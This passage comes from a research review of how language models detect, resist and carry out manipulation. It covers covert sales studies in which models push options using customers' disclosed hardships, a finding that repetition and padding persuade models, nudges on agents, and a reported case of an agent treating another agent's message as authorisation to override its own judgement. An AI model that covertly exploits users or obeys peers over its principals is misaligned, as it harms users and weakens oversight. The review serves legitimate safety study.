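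The most recent evidence comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), who collected 619,600 replies from 15 models acting as sales assistants in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. For each of 540 everyday decisions, they found which of two options a model preferred, then instructed it to get the customer to choose the other. The customer always mentions something personal, such as being anxious or short of money. A detector has to distinguish replies that use this disclosure to push an option from replies that push it in other ways, for instance on its merits.

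GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash, given only a question about whether the reply used the customer's situation to push an option, each scored about 62% on this task, where guessing would score 50%. Small classifiers that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task scored 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. The comparison is a little unfair to the two language models, because the classifiers had been trained on thousands of examples of how the labels were applied. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash are also the lighter models in their families, and stronger ones may do better.

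Training also helped less with kinds of disclosure that the classifiers had not seen. Classifiers trained on all four kinds ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary push 84% of the time. When one kind was left out of training, the figure for that kind was only 73%. So the models tested up to late 2026 readily detect talk that looks manipulative, but they are much worse at distinguishing manipulation from honest talk that looks similar.

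### One sentence in two settings

In a scenario from Jiang and colleagues, an airline customer can choose a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. She tells the airline's assistant that she is very short of money and asks which to take. With no hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her lack of money as the reason. It might have said, for example, "With money this tight, I'd take the voucher."

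Now suppose that the voucher is worth $420 and the refund only $150, and that the customer has to fly home next month anyway. An assistant with no hidden goal could say the same sentence, and it would be good advice. A labeller with a list of tactics could correctly write "appeal to money worries" in both cases, though only the first assistant is manipulating the customer. Here she can tell which advice she is getting by comparing the two amounts. If she were choosing between two insurance policies and didn't understand the small print, the honest and manipulative recommendations might look identical to her.

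Jiang and colleagues tested how much the conversation matters by keeping a reply the same and reversing what the customer had said, for instance from "Money is extremely tight" to "Money is not an issue". The labelling models changed their verdict on 4,226 replies. A promise that the more expensive option will "take the worry away" might exploit an anxious customer but be ordinary sales talk to a calm one. A classifier given only these replies did no better than chance, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

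Even the whole conversation may not reveal whether a business told a model to push an option, because models sometimes do so without instruction. Jiang and colleagues therefore also tested whether a detector could tell which pushes came from a hidden goal. When the assistant had orders to conceal its goal and sound neutral, classifiers trained on open selling ranked its replies correctly only 53% of the time for the commercial models, where chance is 50%. Two human annotators who judged 50 concealed cases got 56% and 66% of them right. Training on a mixture of selling styles raised the classifiers' figure to 84%, so concealment does leave traces, but a detector needs training on the same or a similar kind of concealment to recognise them.

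*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models on 15 tactics, including false urgency and bluffing. The judges read each model's private reasoning as well as what it tells the user. This makes sense for a tactic such as feigning weakness to lower someone's guard, which works only if it looks innocent. But an agent reading a seller's message cannot see the seller's thoughts.

### Hidden influence that means well

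A persuader who hides an aim may still mean well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) separate whether influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong, two questions that detection tests tend to merge. They judge whether influence is manipulative by how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness and whether the persuader has tailored it to the target. Whether it is wrong depends on whose interests it serves. Under this report's definition of manipulative intent, influence meant wholly for the target's good would not count, however well hidden it was.

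Shen and colleagues' study, PUPPET, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. In others its hidden aim was to support the user's wellbeing, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. The researchers prompted it to use manipulative tactics for both kinds of hidden aim, so a tactic alone couldn't show whether the aim was harmful or supportive. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

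Shen and colleagues then ran the prompts from several existing manipulation detectors on the transcripts. Nearly all the verdicts were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. The correlation for MentalManip's prompt was −0.02, and only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly, at a weak 0.14. Four language models did better when asked directly to predict each person's final rating, with correlations between predicted and actual shifts of 0.38 to 0.46. Their predictions were still off by about 14 to 17 points on average.

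As Shen and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean the detectors fail to identify manipulation. A clumsy guilt trip is manipulative even if nobody falls for it. But it does limit what an agent can conclude from spotting a tactic. The agent would know that someone had used a recognised technique, but not whether the aim was harmful or how likely the technique was to work.

### What moves a language model

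These catalogues all describe ways of influencing people, but an agent may be vulnerable to other tactics. *LLM Wardens* (2026) cites research showing that models and people differ significantly in how persuasive they judge a message to be.

Some human persuasion tactics appear to work on models. In Yue and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o played the user, a person with a scripted personality. This simulated user tended to resist less when emotional blackmail and the encouragement of dependency were stronger, with correlations of −0.81 and −0.73. However, GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the person it played had known weaknesses. The result may therefore show how GPT-4o predicts people would react rather than what would sway an agent doing its own work.

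Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models, none of them posing as a person, try to change each other's answers. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a particular wrong answer after the target had answered correctly. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they reply. Showing this text to the target, rather than withholding it, raised these persuaders' success rate on factual questions by an average of 21 percentage points.

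The obvious explanation is that the reasoning made the case stronger. To test this, the researchers replaced the reasoning with padding, random tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or the repeated conclusion, each the same length as the original reasoning.

| Text added to the argument | Targets persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
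| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit of reasoning thus came from its length, and repeating the conclusion worked better than reasoning did. Long arguments can impress people too, but few would trust a speaker more for adding meaningless text. Content still mattered somewhat. Adding another model's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than including no reasoning, probably because that reasoning often contradicted the persuader.

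Evidence from inside one model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests why repetition works. In its final layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. When Zhao and colleagues masked the conclusion, the argument stopped working. This evidence is tentative because, as they warn, attention does not prove cause, and masking the conclusion may simply have removed the answer the persuader was arguing for.

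Targets that used their own reasoning mode adopted the wrong answer less often, by 3.4 percentage points when the persuader withheld its reasoning and by 10.4 points when it passed the reasoning on. Asking ordinary models to think step by step also helped, but less. Topic knowledge could explain these results as well as vigilance could. The targets had already answered these questions correctly, so thinking gave them a chance to work out the right answer again without noticing anything odd about the padding. An agent choosing between two unfamiliar suppliers would not have this advantage.

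### Defaults and suggestions

A nudge changes how someone presents a choice without removing any options, for example by marking one option as the default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models on a game that psychologists had already given to people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which hold different numbers of each kind of prize. The player knows how many points each kind is worth, but has to spend points to find out how many prizes of that kind a basket contains.

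People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when nothing singled it out, and 88% of the time when it was the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku always chose the default, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the human rate. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%. Another version offered a discount for looking at one kind of prize. People were less likely to take the discount when that prize wasn't the best one to check, but the models tended to take it anyway.

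The models were sometimes harder to sway than people. If the suggestion came after they had already chosen a basket, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched less often than people did. Accepting the default was usually a good choice because it was the basket with the most prizes, and models that accepted it earned about as much as people. The early suggestion pointed to a random basket and reduced the models' earnings more. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o matched people's earnings at about 171 points, but with one, no model averaged more than 159, while people still earned 172.

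Neither step-by-step reasoning nor examples of people's games removed the models' sensitivity to nudges. Reasoning may help less here than it did with factual questions because it can't reveal what is in a basket. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the nudges show a gap in the usual tests. A default makes no false claim and puts no emotional pressure on anyone, so a model could be excellent at finding MentalManip's 11 techniques and still not flag it.

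### Knowing one's own weak points

A language model that reads that false deadlines work on shoppers learns about people's weaknesses, whereas a shopper would learn about her own. The model's training text contains long explanations of why people give in to flattery and urgency, but far less about how padding affects language models, and that material concerns earlier models. An agent might therefore be able to explain every tactic in a sales manual and still be swayed by a message that states its conclusion forty times.

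General warnings would not fill this gap, because models have different weaknesses. Most of the models that Cherep and colleagues tested accepted the default too readily when the game first offered it. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly always declined it at first, even when it was the best basket, but often chose the same basket later. Advice to be wary of defaults would have helped some of the other models but could only have made Gemini's habit worse. Developers would have to test each model separately and retest it after every update. Persuaders can exploit a weakness without understanding it. For example, a seller could send a shopping agent thousands of versions of a pitch and keep whichever sells most.

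Developers could put what they learn into the agent's instructions. Zhao and colleagues tried a general version, telling targets to examine the logic and evidence in a message and to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. This made several models harder to persuade, but Zhao and colleagues warn that it can also stop a model from accepting useful information. A narrower instruction, such as not to treat length as evidence, might do less damage, though they didn't test one. The software that passes web pages to a shopping agent could also provide some protection by deleting repeated sentences and removing the "default" label before the model reads the page.

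## Inferring why someone is trying to persuade

A patient who notices her doctor using urgency to persuade her still has to work out why, and how far to believe him. Psychologists have a mathematical model of how a perfectly rational listener would do this, and researchers have compared people and language models with it.

### Reasoning back from the advice

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, consider what the speaker wants as well as what he says. Suppose a neighbour recommends a credit card and may earn a referral bonus if the listener signs up. The rational model assumes that he values each possible outcome at

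λ × the listener's reward + (1 − λ) × his own reward

In this model, λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 he cares only about what the listener gets, and at 0 only about what he gets himself. He favours statements that would lead to outcomes he values if the listener believed them without question. He doesn't always pick the best statement, and another parameter sets how consistently he does.

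The listener knows all this, so she asks how likely this neighbour would be to recommend the card if it were good, and how likely if it were bad. She then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If he would recommend a bad card as readily as a good one, she learns nothing about the card from his advice.

This simplified example uses illustrative numbers that don't come from Oktar and colleagues' work. Every reward is either 0 or 1, and the card has an even chance of being good. The neighbour recommends it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4U)), where U is the weighted sum above. If he is fairly selfish (λ = 0.2) and gets no bonus, U is 0.2 for a good card and 0 for a bad one, so he recommends good cards 69% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. After a recommendation, the listener should put the chance that the card is good at 0.69/(0.69 + 0.50), or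 0.58. The table repeats the calculation with a bonus and with a kinder neighbour.

| Speaker | Bonus | Recommends a good card | Recommends a bad card | Belief that the card is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | No | 69% | 50% | .58 |
| Selfish (λ = 0.2) | Yes | 98% | 96% | .51 |
| Kind (λ = 0.8) | No | 96% | 50% | .66 |
| Kind (λ = 0.8) | Yes | 98% | 69% | .59 |

The bonus lowers belief through what statisticians call explaining away. When an event has two possible causes, learning that one is present makes the other less likely. If a friend is late and the trains have stopped, there is less reason to think she overslept. A recommendation can likewise come from the quality of the card or from the bonus, so a listener who knows about the bonus has less reason to think the card is good.

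The selfish neighbour's recommendation leaves belief at .51, almost exactly where it was before he spoke, and in this example no bonus could push it below .50. A rational listener ignores advice that the speaker would have given anyway, but she doesn't conclude the opposite. An agent would also be wrong to treat a commission as proof that the product is poor.

The effect of the bonus also depends on how benevolent the neighbour is. In the example, the bonus lowers belief by about 7 points for both the selfish and the kind neighbour. It would lower belief by about 11 points for a neighbour halfway between them (λ = 0.5). It would have no effect for a perfectly selfish neighbour, whose advice was already worthless, or for a perfectly altruistic one, who would ignore the money.

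### What people do with the same information

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two experiments that tested the model on people. In the first, 626 American adults imagined getting advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card version, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the referral bonus was $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how good the card was for each of the 16 combinations. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how much each bonus would matter to the adviser. The researchers fed the last two sets of ratings into the rational model and compared its predictions with participants' ratings of the card.

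People believed closer advisers more and well-paid ones less, and payment had less effect when the adviser was closer. Across the 16 combinations, the model's predictions correlated with the average answers at .96 for the credit card, .94 for the house and .99 for the medicine. The model predicted individuals' answers less well. Its predictions correlated positively with the answers of 85% of participants, but the mean correlation was .60.

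Even the high figures don't show that anyone used Bayesian reasoning. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the bonus from the adviser's benevolence, explained about 32% of the variation in people's answers, the same share as the rational model. That model was better only at predicting how the effect of a bonus changed from one adviser to another.

The second experiment, with 555 people, was a harder test because it gave the adviser and the listener a common interest. The card company now split the bonus equally between them. In the other two versions, estate agents earned high commissions on good houses that had to sell quickly at a steep discount, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. A large payment to the adviser was now good news for the listener, so the rational model predicts more trust as the payment grows, while the subtraction rule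 still predicts less. People did trust more as the payment grew. Their average answers correlated at .96 with the rational model in all three versions, and at −.59, −.21 and −.49 with the subtraction rule.

The illustrative example can also cover this case if we assume that three in four cards are good when they carry a shared bonus, but only one in four when they don't. After the selfish neighbour recommends a card, the belief that it is good should be .32 without a bonus and .75 with one. Nearly all of the difference comes from knowing about the bonus, and when there is one, his advice adds less than one percentage point.

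People may still use simple rules and switch between them, subtracting the bonus when only the adviser gets it and adding it when both sides share it. The researchers accept this, but point out that such switching makes sense only because it approximates the rational model. Participants in the second experiment also had help from an explanation of why the bonus was good for them, and the researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood this.

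Participants in both experiments were told who was advising them and what that person stood to earn, so the experiments measured whether people can combine these facts, not whether they would think to ask about them. There is also evidence that people discount self-interested advice too little. In some economic games, one player can send another a free, non-binding message. Standard theory predicts that these messages will carry no information when the players' interests conflict. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites studies in which receivers trusted the messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) describes limits in how people reason about evidence selected to mislead them.

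A recommendation is also an unusually simple kind of persuasion. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, applies Bayesian reasoning to selective truths. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved, but leaves out that most did not. A listener who asked only how much to believe him would be misled, because his report is true. She has to ask what else he could have said, as the diner does when a restaurant's page has no hygiene grade.

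### Advice with the motive attached

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, ran three experiments on motivational vigilance in language models. In the first and simplest, they tested only whether a model treats advice differently from information that nobody meant the model to have.

They adapted a game that Watson and Morgan (2024) had used with people in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour than the other. The first player gets easy pictures, and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either a number the first player offers as advice or the first player's real answer, "spied" without permission. The second player can then revise the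 guess. In some games both players win if either is right. In others only the better player wins, so the first player has a reason to lie.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses less after receiving advice than after spying on the other player's answer, as people do. They also moved less when the players were competing, and this effect was stronger than in people. Asking the models to reason step by step made them move further in every condition. In three cases out of four, they moved more than 60% of the distance to the other player's answer, compared with 34% to 37% for people. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive trust, but it may not be, because the models' first guesses were right only 18% to 44% of the time and the other player had easier pictures.

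The second experiment used the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, again for financial, property and medical decisions. In separate conversations, each language model rated the recommended option, the adviser's trustworthiness and the value of the incentive to the adviser. Wu and colleagues put the trustworthiness and incentive ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the language models' ratings of the recommended option.

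GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the rational model's at .91 on average. Three other large models, Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between .79 and .88, and three small models scored between .29 and .61. GPT-4o's ratings were closer to people's, at .94. Reasoning models did worse than the large non-reasoning models, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scoring about .7 and DeepSeek-R1 only .33.

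DeepSeek-R1's average combines very different results from two roles. When the adviser was speaking to the model itself, its correlation was .79. When a user had received the advice and asked the model for help, it was −.14, so the adviser's motives had practically no sensible effect on its ratings. The second role is closer to an agent's normal work. But the comparison between reasoning models and the rest is shaky, because Wu and colleagues ran the reasoning models 10 times per setting and most of the others 40 times. They also capped the output at 750 tokens, which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning can easily exceed, so some of its poor ratings may have come from interrupted reasoning.

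These correlations measure how consistent each language model's judgments were with its own opinion of the adviser, which the rational model took as its starting point. A language model that trusted strangers more than spouses could score .9 by applying that opinion consistently. The large models' ratings closely matched people's, however, which suggests that their opinions were ordinary. A high score also doesn't establish Bayesian reasoning, because the 16 cases varied how close the adviser was and what the adviser earned, and subtracting one from the other works nearly as well in those cases as the full calculation. Shared bonuses distinguished the two methods in people and would be easy to add to the test for language models.

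### Three hundred sponsored videos

An agent will seldom be told exactly how much someone earns for a recommendation. For their third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, for products ranging from NordVPN to AG1 nutrition. They removed the brand names so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of the products. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the quality of each product, how much the channel gained from the deal and how far the channel could be trusted with its viewers' wellbeing.

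The match with the rational model nearly disappeared, with correlations ranging from −.01 to .19 across the three models and four ways of asking. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the end of the prompt asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, eight of them significantly. The best was GPT-4o's, which went from about zero to .31 when it answered directly on behalf of a user. Prompts about bias or conversational norms helped less.

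Researchers found something similar in children, who often need a prompt to recall what they know about advertising. GPT-4o could already use incentives when a short story stated them, so the extra sentence probably drew its attention to something it could work out. The improvement can't have come merely from lowering every product's rating by the same amount, because that wouldn't change the correlation. For the same reason, the correlation can't show whether the prompt made the models too suspicious overall.

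Wu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding detail distracts the language models, since their ratings fitted the rational model better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest. For example, GPT-4o with the added sentence scored .39 on short transcripts and zero on long ones when it answered directly as the listener. But six of the 24 figures in this comparison are zero to more than a dozen decimal places, which real ratings are very unlikely to produce. The calculation may have gone wrong, so the effect of length needs checking.

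The sponsorships may also be a less fair test than the short stories. An adviser in the stories could be a stranger or a spouse and could earn nothing or $1,000, whereas every YouTube channel was paid. If the models gave most channels similar scores for trust and gain, a correlation would be hard to detect. The transcripts also describe the products, which a listener should take into account. The models' ratings might fit poorly with a formula that considers only motives partly because the models attended to what the advert said. Wu and colleagues also suggest that the models may have considered the speaker's competence. They compared the sponsorship ratings only with the rational model, so it isn't known whether ratings from people watching the same videos would have fit it better.

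### Newer models

All the models in these experiments are now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. There appears to be no direct retest on current models, so the .91 and .31 figures come from models that few developers would now choose for an agent.

The closest recent evidence concerns sources' track records, not their motives. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has been right more often in the past. They then swapped the two track records, changed nothing else, and checked whether the model's choice followed the better record. They separately asked the models which source had the better record.

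| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models knew which source had been more reliable, but they used that knowledge very differently. A model that changed its answer only slightly wasn't necessarily wrong, because the scenarios had no single correct answer. GPT-5.4, for example, reacted strongly to whether reports came from independent observations, and independence is also a good reason to believe a report. Still, a developer who only asked the models which source was more reliable would have rated all six nearly the same.

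As with the YouTube prompt, instructions helped some models. Giving two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a principle for weighing evidence raised their sensitivity to track records by 39 and 47 points more than giving them the evidence as a structured record did. A smaller Qwen model did not respond similarly to track records.

Other work from 2026 has found the same gap between recognising a reason for doubt and using it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified every fabricated statistic it saw in isolation, but in a group discussion, fabricated statistics moved its estimate as much as valid ones did. In *CAVEAT* (2026), products near the top of an online shop's search results carried a "sponsored" label, which makes the seller's motive nearly explicit. Adding these listings cut the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%. The agent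 might have misjudged the motive, or it might have favoured the first results without considering the motive at all.

The newest models may do better. GPT-6 Sol followed track records perfectly, and *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) found that, of seven models, only those in the GPT-6 family were good at distinguishing users' corrections from manipulation. But neither study varied what the speaker stood to gain, so a model could do well in both and still be misled by an expert who earns a commission.

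### Working out an opponent in a game

In repeated games, a model has to learn about another player from what that player does in each round, whereas stories and transcripts give it all the evidence about a speaker at once. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer, but the employer adapts too. People and language models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that reasoned about what the employee expected it to do.

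GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned much less until the researchers made them predict the employer's next choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 then earned about as much as people too. Gemini's earnings also rose, from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were worse than chance. A higher score in such a game therefore doesn't prove a better understanding of the opponent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents ranged from a program that didn't reason about the player to one that reasoned about the player's reasoning. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent and did better than people.

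Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, which used players with human motives such as greed and dislike of risk. Several recent models predicted these players' actions almost as accurately as people did. Unlike people, the models did not improve over the rounds, and they could not recognise a player's motive and use it to predict the same player's actions in a different game.

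The two results are compatible. Sohail and colleagues' programs followed rules for responding to the employee, and a model can exploit such a rule without inferring what its opponent wants. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the model's understanding of a player carried over to a new situation. An agent dealing with persuaders has more need of this ability to carry over what it has learned. A seller who has failed with a false deadline may switch to flattery, and an agent can be on guard for both if it has learned that the seller wants it to take the expensive plan, rather than only that the seller invents deadlines. *Under the Influence (2026)* gives an agent external software that keeps a running estimate of an adviser's intentions.

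An agent can also ask about a persuader's motives. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 as a persuader that had to choose arguments to suit what a target knew and valued. It did very well when given this information, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking or inferring. A buyer's agent would be the target rather than the persuader, and o3 is another model from 2025. But if a buyer's agent has the same weakness, it might understand how commissions affect advice and still never ask a salesman whether he earns one.

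### The whistleblower's motives

In all the experiments with advisers, the researchers told the models which motive to consider or asked them to rate it. Two studies of whistleblowing compare the motives that people and language models attribute to someone when the text doesn't say why he acted.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models' ratings of a physician, Dr Bauer, with those of two groups of people. Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. The models' ratings of his character rose and fell across these cases in broadly the same way as people's, but their ratings of his motives differed. On a six-point scale, the models rated his wish to help others 1.13 points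 higher on average than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm his colleague 1.07 points lower.

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found much the same profile in four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. They also looked at free-text answers from an earlier study, in which 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on what he did, 8.5% to 16.3% of them named a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, named such a wish 0% to 1% of the time when completing a sentence about Stephan's reasons.

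Wu and Shi then added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about moving an armchair, it did so in 0% to 7%, so the grudge, not just the extra text, caused the change. The model could attribute malice, but rarely did so without a stated reason.

There are two possible explanations: the model infers malice but doesn't report it, perhaps because developers have trained it not to speak ill of people, or it hardly infers malice at all. Ratings alone can't distinguish these, so Wu and Shi compared the ratings with the model's internal activity. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that tests for a particular pattern in them.

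To train the probes, Wu and Shi wrote 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. For example, a person might report a rule-breaker out of duty in one version and to humiliate him in another. They trained each probe to distinguish one motive from the others, then applied the probes to the whistleblower story just before the model gave its rating. They rescaled the probe reading and the rating so that texts stating the motive outright scored 1 and texts stating an opposite motive scored 0. A rating well below the probe reading would suggest that the model was hiding something.

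For the wish to harm, the probe read 0.10 when Dr Bauer reported internally and 0.16 when he went to the authorities. The model's matching ratings were −0.02 and 0.01, and neither difference was statistically significant. The model therefore seems to represent malice only weakly and to report roughly what it represents. However, it overstated good motives. When he reported internally, the probe for concern for others read 0.05 but the model's rating was 0.79. For duty, the probe read 0.69 and the rating was 1.18.

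A low reading means little if the probe can't detect the motive. When the story explicitly stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the malice probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence giving him cause for resentment raised the reading by 0.24 and the malice rating by 0.20. The probe for self-interest was less reliable. A sentence about his rivalry with the colleague for a job raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03. Evidently the model could use a selfish motive that this probe barely registered. The finding that nothing was hidden is therefore better supported for malice than for self-interest.

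Wu and Shi also pushed the activations directly towards the pattern for texts about malice. This raised the model's ratings of malice to the human level, which is evidence that the pattern affects its answers. But it also raised the ratings of self-interest and made the model overstate concern for others even more. The probes were applied to a single model with 12 billion parameters, and they can detect only one kind of pattern. The results don't show whether a large commercial model also lacks the suspicion or has it but doesn't express it.

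### From whistleblowers to salesmen

The whistleblower studies don't show that models are too charitable to notice manipulators. Dr Bauer is fictional and the story gives no true motive, so there is no correct answer against which to judge the models or the people who suspected him of spite. Seeing hostility that isn't there is also a fault, and Wu and Shi note that clinicians associate it with aggressive children and with paranoia. Most readers also approve of what Dr Bauer does, and they judge him as outsiders, whereas a salesman's listener is judging someone who hopes to influence them.

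Malice is also less relevant to most persuasion than self-interest, because manipulation requires no ill will towards the target. A broker who steers a client towards a high-commission fund might be fond of her. The models rated the whistleblower's self-interest lower than people did, but they don't always overlook this motive. When Stephan kept quiet about his colleagues, self-interest appeared in all of Gemma's answers and 81% of people's.

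The effect of the added sentence is the part of the result most likely to carry over. Gemma rarely mentioned hostility until the story gave a reason for it. GPT-4o used incentives well when a story stated them but poorly when it had to identify them from a sponsorship. These results come from different models and tasks, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. If the pattern holds for current agents, they will cope well with a broker who discloses his commission, as regulations may require, but badly with one who doesn't. Like six-year-olds, they might think of self-interest only after learning that a claim was false.

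In a simple, direct test, people and language models would read the same sales pitch, with no mention of how the salesman is paid, and say in their own words why he recommended the product. The researchers would then add either that he earns a commission or that he earns the same whatever the customer buys, and ask again. The fixed-pay version is necessary because a model that always answered "for the money" would get it wrong but could otherwise look perceptive.

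## Knowing about manipulation and acting on it

Adults who can explain a sales tactic don't always think of it when someone uses it on them. Psychologists have studied what brings this knowledge to mind. Their findings suggest what to look for in language model agents, which may also fail to use some of what they have learned about manipulation.

### When adults use what they know

One obstacle is having too much else to think about. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) reports selling experiments in which mentally busy customers judged a salesperson more sincere than onlookers did, unless the ulterior motive came easily to mind. A shopper who is comparing two jackets and working out whether she can afford either may simply enjoy hearing that the more expensive one suits her. A friend waiting nearby has more time to wonder whether the salesperson says this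 to everyone.

People's state of mind matters too. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, showed 129 students an advertisement for Calan, a camera brand. Some had first listed their hopes and dreams, which inclines people to look for gains, and the others their duties and obligations, which inclines people to guard against mistakes. The advertisement cited a study in which consumers preferred Calan's pictures, but its three versions differed in who had done the study and whether they named the rival brands. The table gives the students' average opinion of Calan on a seven-point scale.

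| Source of the study | Rivals | Hopes in mind | Duties in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Reports* | Named, such as Canon and Kodak | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| *Consumer Reports* | "The leading brand" | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Calan itself | "The leading brand" | 2.89 | 3.21 |

Both groups disliked the version in which Calan had tested its own camera. Only the students with duties in mind were put off by the unnamed "leading brand", and some of them asked in their written comments which brand it was. These students liked the first version as much as the other group did, so their reaction wasn't simply due to a bad mood.

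In a second experiment, 82 students all saw the version with *Consumer Reports* and the unnamed rival. Some had first read a newspaper story about a chief executive who faked his company's profits, and the others a story about a new Volkswagen. Among students with hopes in mind, the fraud story lowered the average opinion of Calan from 3.55 to 2.42. It had no significant effect on students with duties in mind, who were already on guard.

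The students learned nothing about cameras or advertising from the fraud story, so it probably prompted them to use knowledge they already had. But as in the trial with the Nutella advert, they may have become more suspicious without becoming better judges.

People can also see through a persuader and still do what he wants. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) studied people who earn a reward for recommending a product to someone they know. Thinking of the relationship as an even exchange between equals, rather than as a market transaction, made people judge the recommender as less sincere but also made them more willing to take up the offer. In a second study, recommenders who disclosed that they were being paid made a better impression, but only on listeners who could give the conversation their full attention. A listener's attention can therefore help an honest persuader, much as Isaac and Grayson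 found that persuasion knowledge can.

### Six agents and an adviser

Agents can also set aside their own judgement. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, one agent had just reasoned that it should not do something when it took another agent's message as authorisation to do it. The incident partly motivated *Under the Influence*, in which Robinson and colleagues gave agents an adviser whose aims the agents did not know.

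The agents ran on six models from 2026 and worked on three kinds of task. In web navigation, they followed links between real websites to find a safe download of a video game demo, and failed if they reached a virus or ran out of moves. In online shopping, they had to choose the best of four real listings for the same kind of item, one of which was a scam. In code merging, they had to pick the only one of four changes that safely repaired a security flaw. There were four navigation tasks, ten shopping tasks and ten code merging tasks.

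The adviser was another model, GPT-5. The researchers told it either to help the agent or to mislead it, and showed it information the agent didn't have about the right or wrong choice. Its messages were a sentence or two long and had to give reasons rather than just ask for trust. The agent's instructions said only that it would hear what "another player" thought it should do.

In one shopping task with listings for 1969 Camaros, the bad adviser recommended a convertible priced at about $40,000, roughly half the price of some of the others, and called it the best value. The good adviser cited the same low price as a reason for caution and recommended a different car. An agent that recognised only pressure or flattery would find little to object to in either message.

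The table shows how often the agents succeeded, averaged over the six models.

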